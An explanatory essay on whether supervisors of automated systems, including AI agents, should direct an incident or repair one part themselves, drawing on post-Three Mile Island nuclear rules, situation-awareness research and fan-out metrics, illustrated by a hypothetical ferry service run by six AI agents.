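# Command or hands-on: the role of human supervisors of AI systems during incidents

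## The question and the terms it uses

When a largely automated system goes wrong, its supervisor can direct the whole response or take over one part of it personally. The supervisor is the person who answers for the whole operation, whether people, automation or AI agents carry out its tasks. Under American nuclear practice since the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the supervisor of a reactor's crew is supposed to keep the broad view and not become absorbed in any single operation. People who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human input, now face the same choice. It is an open question whether the nuclear advice suits them and how following it affects their understanding of events.

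Suppose a ferry company sells tickets through an online service run by six AI agents, and one supervisor watches them all at night. One agent takes payments, another keeps the bookings database, and the other four answer customers, install software updates, publish the timetable and add or remove servers. At 02:10 the bank's system slows down. The payments agent treats each late reply as a failure and charges the card again, so some passengers pay twice and hold two bookings. The database agent starts to delete the duplicates, but for some passengers it deletes both bookings. The supervisor wrote much of the payments code and thinks she could repair that agent in 15 minutes, but nobody would watch the other five while she did. Alternatively, she can stop both faulty agents, hold back the night's software update, wake a colleague and have the customer agent warn passengers. The repair would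 then wait for someone who knows the code less well.

The second course is the command role, which means directing the response, setting priorities and watching the whole incident while other people or machines do the tasks. In July 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force described the role similarly, as keeping an overview, making decisions and directing operations, and contrasted it with "an operator's role". The operator's role is hands-on work, which means personally carrying out one task, such as moving a control, debugging one fault or steering one agent. Rewriting the payments agent's retry rule is hands-on work, and so is typing corrections to that agent one after another until the double charges stop, even if the supervisor feels she is only supervising.

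A supervisor in command still has work to do, such as choosing what to monitor. The Department of Energy's *Selection, Training, and Qualification of Shift Supervisors*, a training guide for the US government's own nuclear facilities, includes an exercise in which several tasks run in parallel and the trainee must say which indication to monitor to keep an overall perspective. At the ferry company, a good answer might be the number of passengers who have paid and hold a valid booking, since both faults reduce it.

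Situational awareness is what the choice between the two roles puts at risk. It means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The definition goes back to Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of people at work with machines), and IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineers' association, describes her three-level model as the most widely adopted. Each level has its counterpart in the ferry incident:

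- Perception is picking up the relevant facts. The supervisor sees that payment retries are climbing and that the count of valid bookings is falling.
- Comprehension is fitting the facts together. She realises that the two alarms have one cause, because the double charges create the duplicates that the database agent then deletes. Repairing the database agent alone would leave the source of the trouble running.
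- Projection is working out what happens if nobody acts. At 03:00 the nightly backup will overwrite the last good copy of the bookings, so she has fifty minutes from the first fault before the deletions become permanent.

IEEE notes that each level depends on those below it. A supervisor who never looks at the backup schedule can't project the loss, however well she understands the payments fault. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) names attention and working memory as critical factors that limit what operators can take in and interpret. The attention she gives to the payments code is not available for watching the clock. But people who only watch a system can also lose awareness of it (the out-of-the-loop problem), so staying away from the task does not guarantee a clear view of it.

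Awareness is also different from performance. Endsley's slides, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, show situation awareness, decision making and performance as separate stages, each feeding the next. The ferry supervisor might understand everything and still choose badly, or she might repair the payments agent very quickly without knowing that a backup was about to run. A study that times repairs therefore measures performance, and any conclusion about awareness requires a further inference.

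Some nuclear training uses the term "situational awareness" more narrowly. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, the situational awareness "tool" is a pause of a minute or two on arrival at a job to check that the equipment and hazards are as expected. This is a sensible habit, but it covers much less than Endsley's three levels.

### Who works in a nuclear control room

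The nuclear advice makes sense only if the reader knows what kind of crew regulators wrote it for. Titles vary between plants, but the Commission's manual describes a typical arrangement. Its example for a single operating reactor has twelve people on a shift, five of whom have the jobs most relevant here.

Two of the five are reactor operators, who hold licences and work the controls. One watches the main panels and makes routine adjustments. The other handles tests and other work that would distract the first. In an emergency, hundreds of alarms may go off at once, and the manual suspends the formal response to each one. The operators still acknowledge every alarm but report only those that point to failing equipment or worsening conditions. An operator who sees that the reactor's safety is in jeopardy shuts it down without needing permission. The same applies to starting a safety system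 by hand when an operator sees that it has failed to start automatically.

The control room supervisor, whom the manual calls the unit supervisor, holds a senior licence and directs the operators. In an emergency, the supervisor typically leads short briefings when the crew moves from one part of the emergency procedures to the next. Everyone on the crew contributes, so that they have the same understanding of what has happened and what comes next.

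The shift supervisor ("shift manager" in the manual) ranks above the control room supervisor and is both the senior licensed person in charge of the crew and the senior manager on site during the shift. The shift supervisor declares the emergency, notifies plant management and the Commission, and serves as emergency director until a designated manager takes over. The shift technical advisor gives the crew an independent assessment of the accident. This post was created after Three Mile Island. The advisor knows reactor physics and thermodynamics, need not hold an operator's licence, and does not operate the plant.

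Most of the other seven are non-licensed operators who work on equipment outside the control room. They also matter to the comparison because they let the people inside stay there.

At the ferry company, one person fills every human post on this list. When a valve fails in the manual's plant, one person under the shift supervisor gives the order, another turns the switch, and a separate engineer asks whether the diagnosis is right. The shift supervisor loses fairly little by following advice to stay out of the detail, since somebody competent is already dealing with it. A ferry supervisor who followed the same advice would have to leave the work to an agent that has just failed or a colleague who is asleep.

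### Touching the controls, absorption and the overall view

Arguments about command often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether the supervisor touches the controls, whether one task absorbs the supervisor's attention, and whether anyone else is following the incident as a whole.

Touching the controls is the easiest to observe and probably the least informative. The ferry supervisor touches them if she stops both agents with a command of her own, but this takes seconds and serves the whole response, and she can then look up again. In a nuclear plant, touching means more because the desk is some distance from the panels. The 1979 task force remarked that the size of a control room rules out a direct analogy with aircraft, where the pilot has the controls within reach. It wanted the shift supervisor to do the pilot's thinking while operators worked the controls.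 A supervisor of AI agents is physically more like the pilot, because every agent is a window on the same screen. She can open a window without anyone seeing, and may hardly notice it herself, whereas a crew can see a shift supervisor walk over to a panel.

A supervisor can become absorbed in a task without doing any of it by hand. Suppose a supervisor reads an emergency procedure aloud while an operator carries it out. The Commission's manual describes a common way to keep one's place, which is to circle each step, read it, perform it and then strike it through. It also describes a three-part exchange for orders, in which the speaker gives the order, the listener repeats it and the speaker confirms. A supervisor who does both for every step is fully occupied with the next line on the page, and may be the last person in the room to notice that the plant no longer matches the procedure.

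Approving an agent's actions one by one can have the same effect. Suppose the ferry supervisor leaves the repair to the payments agent but requires it to ask before each command. To answer each request responsibly, she has to remember what the earlier commands changed and work out what this one will do. By the thirtieth request she has followed the repair about as closely as if she had typed the commands herself, and the backup has run. Approving without thinking would free her attention, but it would make the approvals worthless.

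Paperwork also takes up supervisors' attention. The task force complained in 1979 that shift supervisors were spending time on chores such as scheduling overtime and meal money. An emergency adds more duties that don't involve operating controls. Under the Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for the Selection, Training, and Qualification* (1999), an earlier edition of the training guide, managers should assess whether new supervisors can keep track of what the crew is doing while also carrying out the duties of emergency director.

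Whether anyone else has the overall view is a question about the crew more than the supervisor. If the ferry company had a second person on duty whose only job was to watch all six agents, the supervisor could give the payments code her full attention at much lower risk. The shift technical advisor plays a similar role in a nuclear crew, but does not command. Extra duties can weaken this protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 175*, a review of shift staffing, records that the regulator encouraged plants to combine the advisor's post with that of a senior operator, and that some plants had also given shift staff fire-brigade or security duties. An organisation chart can therefore show two people with a broad view when only one, or neither, would have it in an emergency.

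### Three positions

One answer to the ferry supervisor's dilemma is to stay in command. The Department of Energy's training guide lists "remaining in a supervisory role" among a shift supervisor's responsibilities, particularly in abnormal and emergency operations, along with avoiding anything that might detract from oversight. The reasoning is that a crew can usually find someone else to do a task, but it is hard to notice that nobody is watching the whole situation until something has gone wrong. This position is strongest when capable people or machines are available to do the tasks, and weaker when the supervisor delegates to the agent that has failed.

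The opposite answer is to let the most expert person take the hardest task, even when that person is the supervisor. The nuclear documents contain the premise for this answer but not the conclusion. The task force observed that many shift supervisors had spent years as control room operators before their promotion, so a rule that keeps them from the controls may leave the crew's most skilled operator idle. At the ferry company, every minute of delay brings more double charges. But the hardest task is not necessarily the most important one. Repairing the payments agent takes an expert. The 03:00 backup would make the deletions permanent, and anyone who remembers it can postpone it.

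A third group would have the supervisor move between the two roles as the incident develops. She would step in for a task that needs her, step back to look at the whole situation, and perhaps step in again. The same government guidance that tells supervisors to keep their distance also contains some support for this. The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for the Selection, Training, and Qualification* (1993) calls for training in when, and how far, managers should involve themselves in subordinates' work. But it lists this among administrative skills such as delegation and record-keeping, so it is weak support for practice in an emergency. The later training guide is more relevant. Its trainees go through a series of operating tasks and judge how far the shift supervisor should be personally involved in each. They also work out what manual intervention would do when an automatic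 system is about to act anyway, a question that applies easily to AI agents. If the payments agent is about to refund the double charges, a supervisor who starts refunding them herself may pay passengers back twice.

When a supervisor moves between roles, the hard part is returning from hands-on work to command. She has to notice when to step back, and an absorbing task is likely to make her less able to notice. The same lesson in the training guide warns supervisors against being so drawn into one problem that they lose their overall perspective. A timer or a colleague with orders to interrupt might help, but either has to be in place before the incident starts.

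Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Theories of attention explain how either role could reduce awareness, but not how often it happens. Official rules record what regulators concluded, but don't prove that the rules work. Investigations examine single emergencies in detail, while airline accident records cover many more cases in less depth. Studies of resuscitation teams and nuclear crews, along with experiments on people who supervise automation and AI agents, can compare ways of working, often in simulators. Accounts of AI systems in use come closest to the ferry supervisor's situation.

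## Why hands-on work can narrow awareness, and why distance can too

Hands-on work can reduce a supervisor's awareness of an incident because it uses up her limited attention. Distance can also reduce it, because people who only watch lose knowledge and skill over time.

### What close work costs

The ferry supervisor can only switch attention between the payments code and the other five agents. Begault, Christopher and colleagues call the belief that people can attend to two tasks at once the "multitasking myth" in their NASA report, *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (2016). This limit applies even to an expert who is calm and rested.

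The kind of effort also affects what people notice. Begault and colleagues summarise experiments by the psychologist Nilli Lavie and her co-workers, in which people doing a demanding visual search more often failed to notice a sound, even when they expected it. Load on working memory instead made irrelevant things more distracting. If these results carry over to incidents, a hands-on supervisor reading dense code might not hear an alarm, while one in command, holding the state of six agents in her head, might hear everything and turn to whichever message came last.

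Stress can further reduce what people notice. Attentional narrowing, which aviation researchers usually call attentional tunneling, means focusing so closely on one task or signal that others go unnoticed. In the classic explanation, *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, Easterbrook (1959) argued that emotional arousal makes people use fewer of the cues around them and neglect the peripheral ones. Arousal should therefore help performance when the central cues are enough and hurt it when the task also depends on peripheral ones.

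On this account, whether the supervisor touches the controls matters less than what she treats as central. If she treats the payments agent's retry rule as central, the 03:00 backup becomes peripheral and she may well forget it. The same stress could even help if her central cue is the number of valid bookings. But Easterbrook was reviewing work on hungry rats, copy typing and telegraphy, so applying his principle to people in charge of others is an extrapolation.

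Stress also depends on whether people think they can cope. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance* (Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan, 2015) adopts a model in which a challenge first concentrates attention and may improve performance. If the situation is threatening and people are unsure they can manage it, they become anxious, and anxiety degrades attention and working memory. By that reasoning, the ferry supervisor might stay calm in the payments code, which she largely wrote, and do much worse with an agent she hardly knows. Dismukes and colleagues urge caution here because few studies have tested expert pilots under well-controlled conditions.

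Attentional tunneling is keeping attention on one channel of information, one diagnosis or one goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm from neglecting the rest. Begault and colleagues take this definition from *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005). By this definition, fifteen minutes in the payments code may be reasonable on a quiet night but a serious lapse when a backup is due. A supervisor who does no hands-on work can tunnel too, for instance by deciding that the bank is to blame and reading every new alarm as confirmation. Wickens lists both fault management and complacency about automation among the conditions that produce tunneling, so it can affect either role. Whole teams can tunnel as well. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) describes entire aircrews fixating on one stimulus, such as a warning signal.

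The definition is hard to apply fairly to accidents, because the harm from neglecting something is often clear only afterwards. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily conclude that somebody concentrated for too long.

Looking up from a repair takes time as well. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe a switching interval in which a person regains awareness of a robot's state while the robot's performance may keep falling. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of programmers running several AI coding agents at once, cites earlier work that identifies context switching as the main burden of working this way. A supervisor who glances away from a repair to check another agent must switch context twice, once when she turns to the agent and again when she returns to her half-finished change. For the sake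 of the repair, at least, she has good reason to postpone each glance.

Meanwhile, the other agents may need direction. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human, who can answer at most one question per period. Each answer delays the other tasks in the queue. By the same logic, a supervisor who repairs one agent by hand delays any others that need an answer, and for much longer.

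Some agents won't wait. As *When Should AI Agents Ask?* notes, an agent can in practice proceed on its best guess and redo the work if the guess turns out wrong. This is fine for a draft timetable but not for deleted bookings. Under one method in the study, agents search more and ask less when the human is scarce. A quiet screen may then mean only that the agents have adjusted to her absence. (In a human crew, juniors may keep quiet out of deference to a busy senior.)

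### What distance costs

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument against leaving people to watch machines, writing mainly about process plants. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. But operators can do this properly only with the knowledge that comes from controlling the process.

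Supervisors at a distance lose knowledge of the current state first, and this loss is the core of the out-of-the-loop problem. According to Bainbridge, an operator in control keeps in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions about the process, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over an automated plant quickly has to act on minimal information. In Endsley's terms, she may perceive the alarms but will struggle with comprehension and projection.

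Operators also lose skill when they don't use it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again. If so, she will find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction. She is also taking over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge adds that a supervisor called in to help will be no better prepared unless she has kept in practice herself.

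The same applies to knowledge of how the system works. People retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The ferry supervisor can consider repairing the payments agent because she wrote much of its code, but a successor who had only ever supervised agents might not have that option.

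Watching is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Alarms can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

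Users of current AI systems describe something similar. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reported staying active in an interaction without necessarily reasoning about its content, and their attention often shifted elsewhere while an agent worked. One participant realised how little they had been checking only after an AI cited a nonexistent article. These are recollections of ordinary use, so they make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it matters in an incident.

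Finally, a distant supervisor depends on what other people and the machines report. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control. At the ferry company, the server agent might keep adding servers to cope with the payment retries, which would keep the website fast and remove one of the more visible symptoms. Almost thirty years after Bainbridge's paper, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies she described persisted.

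All this is a weaker argument for hands-on work during incidents than it may seem. Bainbridge remarks that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at as part of their control task, but may be poor at noticing changes in others. A supervisor who repairs one of six agents is in the loop for that agent only, and has less time to watch the other five. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. Either would maintain a supervisor's skill without requiring her to take the controls in an emergency.

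*Ironies of Automation* even contains some evidence for the command role. Bainbridge reports a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots to think about other things. She also quotes Sinaiko's observation that people were willing to leave decisions to a computer when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Supervisors may therefore be most tempted to take over when they have the least attention to spare.

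### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have tried to put a number on how far one person's attention will stretch. Crandall and colleagues use two averages. Neglect time is how long a person can be expected to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person must then be expected to spend with it to bring it to peak performance. The fan-out, which is the largest number of identical and independent robots that one person can manage, is roughly:

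fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots the person can handle while the first one runs alone, and the "plus one" is the first robot. In Crandall and colleagues' example, three interactions fit into one neglect time, so one person can manage four robots.

Suppose each ferry agent can run unattended for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention. The fan-out is 5 ÷ 1 + 1 = 6, just enough for the six agents. If hands-on work lengthens the average interaction to two and a half minutes, the fan-out falls to three, and at five minutes it falls to two.

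Crandall and colleagues also give a test for mixed teams: each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to deal with the team. An unbroken 15-minute repair fails this test, since the other agents can wait only five minutes. The supervisor could instead do one minute of the repair in each six-minute round. Every agent would get attention in time, but even if switching took no time, the repair would take almost an hour and a half, and the backup would have run by then.

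The "plus one" assumes that a robot keeps working throughout the interaction. Otherwise, the formula disagrees with the one in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, so it equals the neglect time plus any part of the interaction the robot spends working. If the ferry supervisor has to stop each agent to deal with it, her fan-out is five, one fewer than the number of agents she has.

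There are other reasons to treat the result as an upper limit:

- Olsen and Wood found that their first measurements of neglect time were consistently too long. Users redirected robots before they got stuck, or didn't trust them to work out small problems.
- Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, partly because the person has more to remember.
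- Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, note that the model assumes orderly switching from one robot to the next and ignores false alarms.
- *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long the person thinks it can. In its experiment, both of the commonly used models overestimated fan-out.

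Designers still use the estimate. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for a study, based on interaction times of about 51 seconds for replanning a route and 38 seconds for manual control. The 38 seconds include five for regaining awareness of the drone.

Neglecting an AI agent can also do more harm than neglecting a robot. When the simplest robot in Olsen and Goodrich's paper falls below the threshold, it has stopped at an obstacle and is waiting, so neglecting it mostly wastes time. But a payments agent below the threshold goes on charging cards and does more damage every minute.

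### An illustration with six streams

Fan-out is a number of systems and doesn't measure the chance of missing a fault. An example with invented figures can show how the two roles compare on that. Suppose a supervisor in command watches six streams of information, one per agent, for 10 seconds each in turn. She returns to each stream every 60 seconds. If hands-on work in one stream takes 70% of her time, she has only 30% left for the other five, which still need 50 seconds of looking per round. A round then takes 50 ÷ 0.3, or about 167 seconds.

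A fault starts at a random moment in one of those five streams, and she must catch it within 90 seconds. She always looks in time when she is in command, but in 54% of cases (90 ÷ 167) when she is hands-on.

A look is useful only if it reveals the fault. Let the hands-on supervisor succeed in 90% of her looks, on the assumption that contact with the system has kept her knowledge fresh. Her catch rate is then 0.54 × 0.9, or about 49%. The supervisor in command may understand less of what she sees. Call her chance of success at each look q. Ninety seconds is one and a half of her rounds, so half of the faults get one look and half get two. If the looks are independent, her catch rate is:

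½ × q + ½ × (1 − (1 − q)²) = 1.5q − 0.5q²

This exceeds 49% once q is above about 37%. Distance would have to damage her understanding badly before the hands-on supervisor caught more faults. The break-even point moves when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Hands-on catch rate | Success per look at which command does as well |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 49% | 37% |
| A second look never reveals what the first one missed | 49% | 49% |
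| Faults are equally likely in all six streams, and the hands-on supervisor catches every one in her own | 57% | 45% |
| Every look takes five seconds longer, for regaining awareness | 32% | 32% |
| The repair is an unbroken 15 minutes, and the fault starts during it | 9% at most | 6% |

The second row is probably closer to real incidents than the first, because a supervisor who misreads a display will often misread it again a minute later. The last row shows how much the hands-on role depends on looking up during the repair. In that row, the supervisor can check for a fault in time only if it begins in the last 90 seconds of the repair.

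The 90% figure favors hands-on work, because if Easterbrook is right, stress should make a supervisor's glances at the other streams worse. But the model doesn't count the benefit of her repair, which may end the incident sooner. It also leaves out alarms that would direct her to the right stream, colleagues who might be watching, and the difference between noticing a fault and knowing what to do about it. The result also depends heavily on the deadline. With ten minutes to catch the fault, the hands-on supervisor gets at least three looks and the supervisor in command gets ten. If the looks are independent, even 37% per look would give the supervisor in command a catch rate of about 99%, so the choice of role would hardly matter for detection.

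### What the theories predict

If attentional narrowing is the main danger, supervisors doing hands-on work should miss changes outside their task, or notice them late. This effect should grow with stress and with the visual demands of the task. Supervisors who do no hands-on work but have settled on one diagnosis should show the same effect. It would count against this account if hands-on supervisors noticed as much outside their task as supervisors in command do.

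If Bainbridge is right, people who have only been watching a system should be slower to diagnose a fault, and clumsier when they take over, than people who have been controlling it. Their disadvantage should be greatest just after the takeover and after long quiet periods, and recent practice should reduce it. Evidence that watchers understand the state of the system equally well would count against her.

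The fan-out estimate implies that one person's results should stop improving once they supervise more than some number of systems, and that this number should be lower when each interaction takes longer. Results that kept improving well past the estimated number would be surprising, because most of the estimate's known errors make it too high.

The two accounts of awareness can both be right about the part of the system that the supervisor is working on, but they differ about faults elsewhere. On the narrowing account, hands-on work makes those faults harder to notice. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to expect the opposite only where working on one part teaches the supervisor about the others. That could happen at the ferry company, where the two faults are linked and someone reading the payments code might work out what is happening to the bookings, though she would learn nothing about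 the backup. A study that tests awareness only of the task in hand therefore can't show which role is better. Researchers also have to test what the supervisor knows about the rest of the system, and they should report how closely the parts are connected.

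## The nuclear rule written after Three Mile Island

American regulators had no such study when they decided how a reactor's shift supervisor should behave in an emergency. They had one serious accident to learn from, and they wrote their rule less than four months after it. The rule appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979), which the industry knows as NUREG-0578.

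### Who was in charge on 28 March 1979

The accident began when the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor through the steam generators. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. The core was uncovered for a long time without the operators realising it. No one had noticed that valves in the backup feedwater system were shut, and the task force suspected that handovers between shifts had helped to hide this. If one shift misses a closed valve and hands over only by word of mouth, every later shift will also assume the valve is open.

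The task force wrote that early in the accident, the shift supervisor "apparently became involved in a particular set of manipulations" at one section of the control console. Later he left the control room to deal with a problem elsewhere in the plant. The task force regarded both as an operator's work. It mainly criticized the training for supervisors, which covered the technical and administrative sides of the job but put no real emphasis on command. It claimed only that this "may have been a factor" in the accident.

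It was also unclear who was in charge, because senior plant managers had gathered in the control room. Only a licensed senior operator may direct licensed operators, so command belonged to the shift supervisor until a licensed manager or another supervisor relieved him. A manager without a licence would have been responsible for the plant's overall safety but would have had no legal authority over the operators and no proven knowledge of the plant's systems. Technicians, radiation-protection staff and operators from other parts of the plant also reported to the control room, and several times somebody had to clear it by force so that the operators could work.

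It is hard to tell how much a supervisor with a broader view would have helped. The emergency procedure for a loss of feedwater did not warn operators that the relief valve would open, or tell them to check that it had closed again. The task force traced this omission to a design calculation in which engineers had assumed that the valve stayed shut, because this gave the highest pressure and so the hardest test of the design. Nobody had worked out what the valve would really do. The task force concluded that training and procedures had not prepared the operators to recognize from their instruments that the core was uncovered. A supervisor who stood back and looked at every panel might therefore have seen all the signs and still not understood them. In Endsley's terms, much of the crew's trouble was with comprehension, and keeping a supervisor away from the controls does little to improve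 comprehension.

The task force also wrote the account early, while a presidential commission and the regulator's own special inquiry were still investigating. Only two sentences in it describe what the supervisor did.

### The wording of the rule

Under the rule, item 2.2.1.a of NUREG-0578, the shift supervisor's highest priority at all times when on duty in the control room is "to maintain the broadest perspective of operational conditions affecting the safety of the plant". The task force warned that in "times of emergency when multiple operations are required in the control room", the supervisor "should not become totally involved in any single operation".

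The rule's reasoning concerns responsibility as much as attention. The task force thought that a plant is safer when one clearly identified person is in charge. It feared losing this benefit if managers gave the supervisor too much paperwork or if the supervisor kept acting as an operator. The item cites no research on attention.

To the same end, the item also requires the supervisor to stay in the control room during an accident until an authorised person takes over. The company's top management must issue and periodically reissue a directive on the supervisor's command duties. A senior officer must review the supervisor's administrative work and pass lesser tasks to people who are not on duty in the control room. If the supervisor leaves the control room during routine operation, a designated lead operator takes command.

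The word "totally" suggests that the rule allows brief hands-on work. The ferry supervisor could type the commands to stop both faulty agents without breaking the rule, but she would break it if she spent 15 minutes in the payments code, because the deletions, the software update, the passengers and the backup also needed attention.

The warning also applies only when several operations are required at once. If the payments agent had been the only thing to go wrong, she could have repaired it herself, although she would still have had to monitor the rest of the service.

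But a supervisor can count only the operations she knows about. The crew at Three Mile Island did not know that the relief valve was open or that the backup valves were shut, so they would have undercounted the operations the accident required. The ferry supervisor would make the same error if she had forgotten the backup. A supervisor who believes there is only one fault has the strongest reason to start repairing it, and she may be badly wrong. The exception for single operations is therefore safest when somebody else has checked that only one is needed.

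The rule became a requirement in stages. In a letter titled *Followup Actions Resulting from the NRC Staff Reviews* (1979), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operating plants to begin carrying out the task force's recommendations as soon as possible and to commit to a schedule within 30 days. By then the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the regulator's safety work, had discussed the recommendations in public meetings and agreed with the substance of all but four. Its comments led the regulator to reconsider how plants might provide a technical advisor. None of the changes described in the letter concerned the supervisor's role.

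The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Post TMI-Requirements* (1980) then gathered in one document, NUREG-0737, every accident-related measure the Commission had approved, after a draft and four regional meetings with the industry. The shift supervisor's responsibilities are item I.C.3. The Commission's *Task I.C*, a later record of what became of each item, covers I.C.3 in one sentence, which says that NUREG-0737 clarified the item and that the regulator issued requirements.

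### How San Onofre applied it

San Onofre, a Californian plant with three reactors, put the rule into an internal procedure, *Shift Superintendent's Authority, Responsibilities & Duties*, which took effect on 25 June 1985. The plant's shift supervisors, called "shift superintendents", were responsible for keeping a broad perspective and were to "refrain from becoming involved in a single operation when multiple operations are in progress".

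This is close to the task force's sentence, but without "totally", it discourages even brief involvement, and without "times of emergency", it also covers a busy but ordinary shift. "In progress" is narrower than "required", because an operation may be required before anyone has started it. When the ferry company's incident began, postponing the backup was required but not in progress. The San Onofre procedure is also milder in other respects. The "broadest" perspective became a "broad" one, and the superintendent's highest priority was to run the plant within its licence, its technical limits and its approved procedures.

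Under the procedure, the superintendent was responsible for the "control room command function" but normally delegated it to the control room supervisor of the reactor concerned. The supervisor had to stay in the control room area and had the same instructions to keep a broad perspective and avoid becoming involved in a single operation. In an emergency, command normally returned to the superintendent, who then had to remain in the control room until the crew had brought the emergency under control or a licensed manager took over.

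Two people might therefore hold command in turn during the same emergency. Superintendents were supposed to tour the plant for at least 30 minutes each shift, so one could easily be elsewhere when trouble started. The control room supervisor had the superintendent's full authority until the superintendent came back. This kept someone in command, but the person who had been watching the reactor then had to hand over to someone whose knowledge of its state was out of date. Bainbridge's warning about sudden takeovers applies here too. The procedure required a proper relief when a manager replaced the superintendent, but it didn't provide for a briefing when the superintendent took command back from the control room supervisor. A company that wakes a senior engineer to take over from the person watching its AI agents would have the same problem.

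The superintendent also had many other duties. In an emergency, the superintendent judged how serious it was, acted as emergency coordinator until a senior manager arrived, and checked that the operators were taking the right steps. The superintendent could also approve a departure from the licence conditions if public safety immediately required it. When the security managers were away, the superintendent was responsible for security as well, and might have to decide whether to shut down the reactors if someone took a hostage. Routine duties included processing staff grievances and making sure that the plant had ordered enough chemicals. Superintendents could also approve time cards, six years after the task force had asked companies to relieve them of such paperwork, but the procedure forbade them to work on special annual assignments while on shift.

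The Department of Energy wrote its *Guide to Good Practices for Shift Routines and Operating Practices* (1998) for the US government's own nuclear facilities. In an appendix of additional guidance, it asks supervisors and technical advisors in the control room to "refrain from manipulating plant equipment". Colleagues can easily see a supervisor touching the controls, but they may not notice when one becomes absorbed, which the department's training guide for shift supervisors warns against.

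| Document | What the supervisor should avoid | When |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0578 (1979) | Becoming "totally involved" in any single operation | In emergencies that require several operations |
| San Onofre procedure (1985) | Becoming involved in a single operation | Whenever several operations are in progress |
| Department of Energy training guide (1993) | Being so drawn into one problem that the overall perspective is lost | At any time |
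| Department of Energy guide to shift routines (1998) | Manipulating plant equipment | At any time in the control room |

The last version would suit the ferry company badly, because a literal ban on touching the system would leave the supervisor unable to stop an agent. The first version suits it best, because under it she can act briefly and knows what to protect while she does. These documents are also old. The Department of Energy has replaced at least one companion to its guides, the *Guide to Good Practices for Control of On-Shift Training* (1993), with a handbook from 2019.

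### The crew behind the rule

A supervisor can stay out of individual operations only if other people are there to carry them out. Section 50.54(m) of the federal nuclear regulations sets the minimum number of licensed operators at a reactor site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task I.A* reports that the Commission approved its amendment of the staffing rules in April 1983 and expected little effect on plants, because it had already written most of the changes into their licensing terms. Issue 175, the Commission's later review of shift staffing, notes that the regulation sets no minimum for unlicensed staff, although the crew may need them in an emergency.

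The Department of Energy's guide to shift routines calls for at least two senior operators and two control-board operators on each reactor unit at all times. During an emergency, one senior operator, who is qualified as a shift manager, provides oversight, and the other directs the crew's response.

This arrangement splits the command role between two people. The 1979 task force wanted one person to keep the overview, make the decisions and direct operations. At San Onofre, the superintendent normally took direct command when an emergency began. Under the Department's guidance, the shift manager stays back and lets a colleague direct. The argument is that whoever directs may become absorbed in the emergency procedures.

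At Three Mile Island, the presence of senior people made it unclear who was giving the orders. That is the argument against having a shift manager watch and occasionally correct the person directing the crew. The arrangement could create the same doubt unless the crew know beforehand which of the two decides. Simulator tests of crew roles are more likely than guidance to settle which arrangement works.

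The Department of Energy's training guide gives shift supervisors an active role in oversight. They should diagnose problems themselves by monitoring the plant's readings, comparing likely causes and checking whether the corrective action worked. They should see a problem through to an acceptable solution, "either directly or through delegation". In a fast-moving situation they must set priorities, direct individuals, keep management informed and judge the results, while keeping in mind the plant's overall state and the state they want it to reach. They may have to step in to restore an operator's composure. They should also admit when a situation is becoming difficult to control and ask for help.

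This list does not support a simple rule that supervisors should keep their distance. Diagnosis is demanding and can absorb a supervisor's attention as easily as a repair can. Trainees also learn when to delegate a task, which implies that they sometimes should not. All of this is optional, because the Department tells the contractors who run its facilities that they need not adopt every part of the guide.

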